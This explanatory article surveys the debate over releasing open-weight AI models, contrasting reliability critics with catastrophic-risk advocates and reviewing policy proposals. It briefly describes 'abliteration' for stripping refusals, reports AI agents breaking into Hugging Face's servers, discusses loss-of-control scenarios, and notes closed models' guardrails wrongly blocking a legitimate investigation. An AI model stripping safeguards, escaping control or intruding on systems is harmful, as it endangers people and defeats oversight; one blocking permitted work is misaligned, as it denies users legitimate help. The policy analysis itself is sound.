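# Open-weight AI models: why critics of unreliable AI and catastrophic-risk advocates disagree about releasing them

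## What open-weight models are and who disagrees about them

An open-weight AI model has weights that the public can download. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, change it and share copies without asking the company that made it. Meta, Google, OpenAI and several Chinese companies release the weights of some of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does not release its weights.

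People who often share a distrust of the AI industry disagree about whether to publish model weights. Many critics who think companies oversell unreliable AI want the weights published so that outsiders can check the models and a few firms do not control them. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to limit the release of the most capable models, because nobody can undo a release.

### Weights, and three ways to release a model

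A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights in layer after layer of calculation, and produces a probability for each word or fragment that might come next. Training starts from random weights. Software compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Further training on examples of good and bad answers gets the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. This training changes the same weights and doesn't create a separate file of rules that a developer could lock while publishing the rest, so anyone who can edit the weights can also edit the refusals.

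Claude is a closed model, which means people use it over the internet, through a service that its developer or a partner runs, and never hold the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper, and says some companies control your dealings with the helper while others let you take it home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an open-weight model, so people can download its weights. Moonshot concedes that the model trails the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claims that it beats some closed models at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

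Open-source AI is a stricter category than open-weight AI. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in 2024. It requires terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models, which the company has long promoted as open, don't meet this definition. The Decoder reported that Meta publishes the weights but keeps the training data private and restricts how the models can be used.

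Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, goes much further. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the model's builders, says the weights came with the full training data, the code, checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and the training logs. For a later version, Olmo 3.1, Data Phoenix describes a tool that lets researchers trace the model's behavior back to particular training texts. Most open-weight models offer nothing like this. But Olmo's largest version has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and people who want the strongest downloadable model generally have to accept less openness.

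Even the Initiative's definition has critics, because it lets developers describe data they cannot share instead of publishing them. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Schneier (2024) objected that training data are the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows some of them to stay hidden "makes no sense". He agreed that partially open models need a name of their own.

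"Open-weight" is now the name for models whose weights can be downloaded, but people still often call them open source. CBS News also describes Kimi as open source, using the looser test of whether the source code is public. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with hundreds of corporate signatories, begins with the open-source software pioneers of the 1980s. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to this association in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*. Programmers can use source code to see how a program works and change any part of it, but people who download weights get the result of training without the means to see how it was produced. In his view, they get few of the advantages that made open source popular.

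### Five properties that cut both ways

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out five ways open-weight models differ from closed ones. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. It is a position paper, but it attaches caveats to most of the benefits it lists.

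The most obvious difference is wider access. A university group or a journalist can examine an open-weight model, and a small company can build on one without paying to train its own. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing to train the Llama 2 family cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices. Criminals and hostile governments can download the same file, and conditions on who may have it are hard to enforce. A lack of skill or equipment still holds some of them back. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialized hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

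Anyone who has a model's weights can customize it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples. Developers in Thailand have done this to get better models in Thai. Researchers who simulate online communities need a model that will produce toxic speech, which most closed services would suppress. Customization also matters politically, because with a closed model, one company decides what counts as acceptable behavior for every user. But people can also use open weights to remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. One popular method, "abliteration", finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals and removes it. According to CBS News, the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", though one model can appear many times. Customers have also weakened the safeguards of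 closed models that developers allowed them to fine-tune.

A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending confidential records to the developer. This doesn't always require specialized hardware. Singh, in *Knowledge Nugget*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer with a single consumer graphics card. Many prominent image generators could already run on an iPhone or a MacBook in 2024, and people were using them to make sexual images of women they knew. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that keeping those models out of people's hands was generally not feasible.

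Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. This helps scientists, because developers of closed models regularly retire them, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a retired model. But if a published model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can only stop distributing new copies. Existing copies keep working, and users can share them directly with one another. Both sides accept that developers cannot control released weights. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites it as a reason for concern.

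The last property is weak monitoring. When people run a model on their own or rented machines, its developer by default can't see what they do with it. Companies that specialize in hosting models know which ones they run, so they can exercise some oversight. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it could find them partly because Claude runs under its supervision. But supervision can also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, whose guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Its staff finished the investigation with open-weight models.

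### The two camps

Most people in the dispute would accept all of this. They disagree about which side of each property matters more, largely because they fear different things.

Reliability critics hold that companies overstate what AI can do, and that a main danger is trusting systems that fail. Marcus is one, as are Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and helped write the 2024 paper. A typical worry of theirs is contamination, which occurs when the questions on a test were already in a model's training data. A high score is then weak evidence of the model's ability, and outsiders need information about the training data to check whether this has happened.

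Catastrophic-risk advocates want policy built around mass-casualty misuse of advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic, or around loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop them. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, say in a footnote that they do not consider "speculative AI takeover scenarios", which many catastrophic-risk advocates see as half of the subject.

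These are loose tendencies, and many people don't fit them well. Amodei, for example, is usually counted among those who fear catastrophe. But in the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, his first concern is that authoritarian governments will use superior AI for military dominance and repression. He puts cyberattacks, biological attacks and badly aligned models second. He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies ever having sought a ban.

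It is also easy to confuse doubt about AI's abilities with fear of its unreliability, since one person often has both. The first is about what a system can do at its best, and the second is about how often it fails in ordinary use. Someone can accept that a model solves research-level mathematics and still object to a benefits office relying on it if it gets one file in fifty wrong and nobody can tell which. The difference matters for open weights because the two concerns lead to different arguments. Publishing a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon adds little danger, but this argument for release weakens as models improve. The argument for inspecting an unreliable system gets stronger as more people depend on it, however capable it becomes. Catastrophic-risk advocates have reason to fear unreliability too, since a system that escapes its operators' control has failed to do what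 they wanted.

### How the dispute developed

The argument over releasing models is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes. OpenAI was concerned about mass-produced disinformation, so it released the sizes in stages, from smallest to largest, finishing in November. It found no evidence of misuse during the rollout. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022 went worse. Users quickly got around its filters, and pornographic images resembling real people spread across the internet.

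Meta made the release of model weights a political issue in early 2023. It offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license, but someone soon leaked them publicly. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about how Meta had handled the release. That July, Meta published Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial use. In October, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. In July 2024, the department recommended monitoring these models rather than restricting them.

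Chinese companies then took the lead in open-weight models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time on mathematics and programming tests. After that, anyone proposing limits on American releases had to explain what those limits would achieve if Chinese developers kept publishing. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models under the name gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2.

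Kimi K3 caused a bigger shock in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, it approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and its debut prompted the industry letter of July 24, which urged the US government not to restrict open weights. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, records that Anthropic replied with a statement three days after the letter, and that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies issued a separate appeal on July 28, asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

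The White House sided with openness, at least for American models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that its plan for voluntary government review of advanced AI would leave out open models. By November, the administration was considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also asked for more computing resources for American developers of open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, so they were objecting to the models' Chinese origin rather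 than to open weights.

On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had joined the companies lobbying for open weights. Amazon presented its first open-weight model at about the same time. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* describes the competition it faces. In the latest week tracked as of December 3, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, and American ones for 19%. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, however, and American models still had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter.

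## Why many critics of unreliable AI favor open weights

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, have set out the reliability critics' case for open weights in unusual detail. Much of that case rests on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet. They think it could transform society, but over decades, because companies have to turn each new method into products and organizations then have to change how they work to use them. The benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics after Edison opened his first central power station, partly because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around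 production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic new policies.

They get from this picture to open weights in several steps, some of which they had argued for before 2025.

### Checking what developers claim

The software company Epic sells hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between language models' test results and their performance in real use. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards memorized knowledge,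 which language models are good at, so the score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job.

Cases like these are good reasons for outsiders to test AI systems, but testing doesn't always require the weights. Comparing Epic's alerts with patients' outcomes would be enough to show that the tool failed. The weights are more useful for finding out why a model fails. Researchers who have them can trace the internal activity that leads to a wrong answer, or retrain the model and see whether the fault goes away. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't close their account if it dislikes the results. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs.

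Downloading a model still leaves a lot hidden. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, some research also needs the training data or checkpoints, and developers who publish weights often leave out the documentation.

### Repeating experiments on retired models

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2024, in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, that research on closed models can't be reproduced once the models are retired. Suppose a team reports that a model gives worse medical advice to patients who write in broken English, and the developer later withdraws that model. Another team can put the same questions to the newest version, but if the problem doesn't appear, nobody can tell whether the developer fixed it or the first team made a mistake. Chemists and social scientists who use a model as a research instrument have the same trouble.

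A downloaded copy of a model stays the same for as long as somebody keeps the file, so a second research team can test the same model as the first. To repeat the first team's test exactly, they also need the original prompts and settings, and even then small differences between computers can change an answer.

This is probably the hardest part of the case to dispute, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. But it supports keeping old models available, and publishing the weights on release day is only one way to do that. A developer could also keep running retired models for researchers, deposit the weights with an archive that controls access, or publish the weights when it retires a model, by which time stronger models would usually be on sale.

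### Deciding what a model may do

Narayanan and Kapoor rank the groups that could control an AI system, with governments at the top, followed by model developers, application developers, the organizations that deploy the applications, and users. They would usually put control as far down this list as possible. For instance, a charity that runs a crisis line probably knows better than a model developer what its chatbot should discuss, and if the charity has the weights, it can make changes itself.

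They have political reasons too. In the 2024 article, they called the concentration of power in a few tech companies perhaps the biggest danger of AI and open models an antidote to it, although in a paper with colleagues that year they expected open models to have little effect on the markets for chips and computing power. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is coming. But a dangerous release would also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, so this principle alone doesn't settle whether the state should restrict releases.

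Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in 2024 that open image generators had already proved riskier than closed ones. When people used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of Taylor Swift, the company quickly fixed it, which it could not have done if the weights had been published. Even so, they preferred targeting the platforms that distribute such images to restricting the models.

### Looking for safety outside the model

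An attacker who wants to break into a large company might search social media for employees who reveal a lot about themselves, use a model to write each of them a convincing email, and then use the passwords they give away. The model can't distinguish phishing emails from marketing emails if the request doesn't reveal the attacker's plans. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safeguards inside a model will either block a lot of legitimate work or fail against people who break a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. They compare hoping to build a model nobody can misuse to hoping to build "a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

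So they put the main defenses "downstream", at the points where an attacker has to do something in the world. Email providers filter suspicious messages, browsers warn about malicious sites, and companies train their staff. Against biological weapons, they would rely on controls over the materials and equipment an attacker needs.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, publishing the weights gives up less safety than it seems to, because the safeguards that users can remove weren't stopping serious attackers anyway. They acknowledge that refusals slow down casual attackers. But phishing is a favorable example for their argument, since most requests for a persuasive email are innocent. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a particular virus spread more easily. A company that runs a closed model can also review months of a customer's activity for some of the context that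 the model lacks when it answers a single request, but a developer gives up that check by publishing the weights.

### Why they call nonproliferation brittle

With limited exceptions, Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation for AI, the approach of reducing harm by limiting who can obtain a capability, for example by requiring licenses to build powerful models or by prohibiting open weights. They want governments to focus instead on resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to block, absorb and recover from attacks and failures.

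One reason many critics of unreliable AI favor open weights is that they doubt governments could stop capable models from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. By contrast, many organizations have published everything needed to train a capable model, including code, data and methods. Training keeps getting cheaper, and a government that wants a leading model can already afford one.

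They use the word "brittle" because a society that had relied on keeping the capability scarce would have little else to protect it if the limits failed. That could happen if someone stole or leaked the weights of a closed model, or found a much cheaper way to train one. In their 2026 essay they compare this to a dam, which does more damage when it breaks the longer people have trusted it and neglected other defenses. Limits would also leave more applications dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could expose all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

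They also think nonproliferation encourages developers to build the kind of system that supporters of nonproliferation fear. A developer that doesn't trust users has to leave more safety decisions to the model. To judge whether a request is malicious, the model may need access to the user's search history or other private data. The model then has more autonomy and access than it would if users were responsible for their own conduct.

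These arguments are persuasive against relying on nonproliferation alone, but weaker against using it alongside other defenses, because even restrictions that eventually fail give people time to protect themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They wrote in 2026 that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that government testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They object mainly to governments treating the delay as the solution.

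### What makes an intervention "extraordinary"

The Knight First Amendment Institute published that essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in May 2026. It is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal, because models develop abilities their developers didn't foresee. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but didn't transform themselves into fighter jets. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

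Kapoor and Narayanan define "extraordinary" by three marks:

- The measure is precautionary, which means it restricts people because of harms that somebody anticipates, before there is clear evidence of them.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company that makes a useful tool which criminals could misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

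These three criteria are matters of degree, and a measure doesn't need to meet them all. The more it meets, the stronger the justification they think it needs. They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest. A ban on releasing open weights would meet all three criteria if a president imposed it using emergency powers, but only the first two if Congress passed it after a full debate.

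It is questionable to criticize limits on releasing weights for being precautionary. With most products, a government can wait for evidence of harm and then order a recall. Nobody can recall released weights, so any limit on a particular model has to come before that model does damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they think it is harder to justify when a less restrictive remedy exists. By that standard, the case for limits depends a great deal on whether resilience is a real alternative, and how soon it could be one.

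They also worry that such measures could keep expanding. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict paid access to capable closed models as well as open weights. It might then control which research people can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want extraordinary measures to say in advance whether they would, for example, limit researchers' movement between countries.

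### The comparisons with encryption and bug-finding tools

The US government once tried to keep strong encryption out of criminals' hands. It put export controls on encryption software and proposed that products include a "backdoor" through which officials could read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of a well-known encryption method. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

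Kapoor and Narayanan take from this that governments shouldn't default to restricting a new technology because criminals can use it. The case also illustrates how hard it is to contain software that people want to share. But it isn't much evidence about how dangerous an AI release could be, because encryption is mainly protective. Criminals can use it to hide, but not to find a way into a hospital's network. Kapoor and Narayanan also give a contrasting example, in which Americans accepted much more surveillance by the FBI after terrorists began using dynamite.

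Their comparison with bug-finding tools is closer. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. For years, these tools have found security flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, including criminals. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they could run the same tools with deeper access to their own systems and fix what they found. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models, which build on these tools, should need extraordinary treatment when the earlier jump in bug-finding ability didn't.

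These critics acknowledge that the internet's earlier security crises were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect attackers who use AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. AI agents can do more of an attacker's work than earlier tools such as fuzzers. After a fuzzer finds a crash, a skilled person still has to work out whether it is exploitable and build an attack around it.

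Kapoor and Narayanan were less confident by September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously and that the agents' progress might plausibly give attackers the advantage. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in cybersecurity and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still thought defenders could regain the advantage with the right investment.

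The news in October didn't resolve the question. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes what people called "Black October", a wave of critical security flaws that included one in the software platform GitLab. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain. Lambert, who builds open models, thought this looked like the system working. If defenders were using AI to find old flaws, one would expect a burst of disclosures, but attackers can read them too and use them against anyone who is slow to install the fix.

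### From "AI is overhyped" to "publish the weights"

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) insist that "normal" doesn't mean mundane. They also tell readers who moved toward their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they may have misunderstood it. They don't argue that AI is overhyped and therefore safe to publish.

In the 2026 essay, they separate their claim about slow economic change from their claim about misuse. AI spreads slowly through the economy because organizations have to learn to trust it and reorganize around it, but an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital might take ten years to adopt a system that a thief could use the day it is released. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability.

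Unreliability protects people from attackers less than one might expect. A hospital can't use a system that is right one time in fifty, but a hacker often can, because trying fifty times takes little effort and he will know at once which attempt got in. Unreliability hinders attackers more in biology, where testing each wrong answer may take weeks of laboratory work.

People can doubt that superintelligence is coming and still consider misuse likely. A model can help someone spread a disease without having its own goals or outperforming humans at everything. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* describes Amodei's concern that a capable model could help turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defenses would take years to build.

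In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject warnings that AI threatens human existence but say that the world is badly unprepared for pandemics and cyberattacks, which AI can make worse. They cite a 2019 report, published before COVID, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, but governments didn't pay for it, even after the pandemic. Cyberattacks worry them more, because security specialists have no tradition of modeling catastrophic losses, and Lloyd's, the insurance market, won't cover severe attacks backed by states.

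The case for release depends on downstream defenses being good enough, or becoming good enough in time. Kapoor and Narayanan want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and experts to test the defenses of schools and hospitals. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. But they admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, and that the US federal government isn't known for its competence at this. If the defenses come late, the people who published the weights will have relied on protection that didn't exist yet.

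These critics respond that withholding weights wouldn't gain much time, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, a government could accept that misuse is a serious risk and still decide that a ban would do more harm than good. This point supports their position more strongly than any doubt about AI's abilities, but it depends on other developers continuing to publish weights, and a delay of months would still help a hospital that is fixing its software.

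Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to build resilience that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They put the release of open models in a separate group of measures, which help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that governments pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. With open weights, a government could change course only on later releases, because published weights can't be recalled. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their reasons for thinking that superintelligence is unlikely, and also disputes giving lower priority to risks they call speculative.

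## Why some catastrophic-risk advocates want limits on release

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defenses than try to keep capable models scarce. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe also want better defenses, but doubt they will be ready in time. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave an early, detailed account of why this might justify holding some models back. Many of its authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. They agreed that publishing software and AI models had mostly done good until then, but thought some near-future models would probably be so dangerous that developers should not publish the weights, "at least not initially".

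Dario Amodei shares many of these concerns in Anthropic's July 2026 post. His company earns its money from closed models, and it was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the industry letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed, although they depend on closed models too. Readers may reasonably discount what a company says about its rivals' products, but people with no model to sell start from similar premises. Zhang, then a master's student at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that open-weight releases favor attackers and that developers cannot recall them.

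### Why they expect dangerous abilities

Seger and colleagues are concerned with "extreme risks", meaning serious physical harm or the disruption of things society depends on. They cite an earlier yardstick of tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not reached this level. But they advised everyone to assume the next generation might be dangerous, because developers had often failed to foresee what their models could do, or had found out only after release.

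Several generations of models have appeared since then. The law firm Baker Botts observed in November, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that the incidents that leading labs had recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. This doesn't refute Seger and colleagues, who were recommending a precaution rather than predicting a date, but the argument still rests on what models might do. More people now take that possibility seriously. Stephen Casper and his coauthors write in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that leading developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern.

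Loss of control is a separate problem. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, points out that a careful company can at best keep control of its own systems. If a model capable of escaping human control were public, thousands of people would run it, and some would take no precautions.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

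People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Supporters of open weights concede much of this. Microsoft and Nvidia both signed the industry letter, but they acknowledge in joint guidance for businesses that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people have the weights (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

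The developer of an open-weight model also cannot choose who uses it. Anyone can download the model anonymously, so a person banned from every closed service can still use it.

A criminal who couldn't afford to train a large AI model could easily afford to use one that has been released. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, but that a finished copy could respond to a 750-word prompt for between 0.2 and 6 cents. Some current models need more expensive hardware, but running them still costs far less than training them. The criminal might not need to use the model much, either, since finding a single serious flaw in a power company's software could be enough for an attack.

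### Why irreversibility matters

Suppose a developer discovers a month after launch that its model can give an amateur real help with a biological weapon. If the model is closed, the developer can block the requests, restrict the model to customers it has checked, or switch it off. If the weights are public, it can do none of this because, as Seger and colleagues put it, there is no "undo".

Releasing a corrected version of a model wouldn't solve the problem. People usually want updates to ordinary software because they fix crashes and keep out intruders, but safety updates to a model often remove an ability. Anyone who wants that ability, for good or bad purposes, has a reason to keep the old copy.

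Publishing a model too late is easier to correct than publishing it too early, because a developer can't withdraw it once it's public. Economists say that waiting has "option value", because it keeps a choice open. But researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime, and waiting is only useful if somebody learns something about the model or builds a defense during the delay. Seger and colleagues say that a model too risky to publish now may become safe to publish later, as defenses improve.

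### Why defense may lag behind attack

According to CBS News, the signatories of the industry letter argue that open models help defenders, because defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Experience with ordinary software supports this argument. When somebody publishes a flaw in a web browser, attackers could often have found it anyway, and the browser's maker can usually write a complete fix and send it to millions of computers automatically.

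Seger and colleagues doubt that this applies to AI. They draw on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask how likely attackers and defenders were to get the knowledge without publication, how well each can use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and spread it. Researchers often can't locate the source of a fault inside a model, and their fixes tend to be partial. Some defenses also require changes outside computing, which take longer. But Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, because the balance between attack and defense varies with the model and its use.

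Biology is Amodei's main example. In the July post, he worries that an attacker with a capable model might need only widely available materials to make a pandemic weapon. His best-case example of a defense is Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up COVID vaccines, which he still describes as a multi-year effort. He presents this as a concern rather than a finding, and wants tests to settle it.

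The phrase "widely available materials" points to a disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main defense against biological weapons is to control the materials and equipment. A DNA supplier that screens its customers may stop an attacker even if he has an excellent model. But if he needs only supplies that nobody checks, the model's refusal may be one of the few obstacles in his way.

Zhang argues that the unreliability of AI tools can favor attackers in cybersecurity, a point that reliability critics might appreciate. Defenders have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. But the people who run important systems hesitate to give AI tools control because the tools are unreliable, so the systems that most need protection may get it last. Attackers have little reason to be as careful, since the systems they put at risk, such as hospitals, belong to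 someone else.

Some people who fear catastrophe think open models will matter little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects closed systems to be so far ahead by 2028 that they could probably detect and stop terrorists using an older open model. He says he isn't confident about this. But according to the February essay that quotes him, his prediction seems to require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could set up alone in two years.

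### Four policies that people often confuse

A person can accept all these premises and still oppose a ban on open weights. The main proposals differ in what they would stop and for how long.

A ban on all open-weight models would stop harmless releases along with dangerous ones. Seger and colleagues don't ask for one, and Amodei writes that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He also opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, which US officials had reportedly considered. He argues that this restriction would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The February essay is more reluctant. Its author doesn't support regulating open-source AI today and wants people to look for alternatives while there is time.

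Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Unlike a limit on release, the ban would depend on how powerful a system is, so keeping the weights closed would not exempt a system.

Seger and colleagues' central proposal is a capability threshold, which would let developers publish most models but require them to hold back those above a certain level of danger. Licenses, fines or legal liability would back the threshold if developers didn't cooperate. Many companies already have voluntary thresholds. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company kept from the public because of its cyberattack abilities.

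The threshold for blocking a model is hard to set. Under a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Their objection is especially strong for open-weight models, because a judge would have to act before anyone downloads the weights, whereas a company can be ordered to switch off a closed model after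 launch.

The framework behind the bill covers developers of very large models only if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but Seger and colleagues warn that small, specialized models can also be dangerous. They cite research in which scientists used ordinary drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons.

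Staged release means giving access to more people gradually, as OpenAI did with the four sizes of GPT-2. Under structured access, chosen researchers and auditors examine a model more deeply under set conditions. For a single model, a developer might start with its own online service, then allow structured access, and publish the weights last. Only the last step is irreversible. Seger and colleagues recommend both staged release and structured access. Some people who want more open-weight models support a similar sequence. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that American labs publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, the labs would be protected from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

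Mandatory testing, the policy Amodei supports most clearly, applies to closed models as well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder adds that outside experts would do the testing, and that a government agency could block or pull a model, much as aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft. In the July post, Amodei says all sufficiently capable models should face these tests, while less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities, should be exempt. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were also working on giving the government this blocking power.

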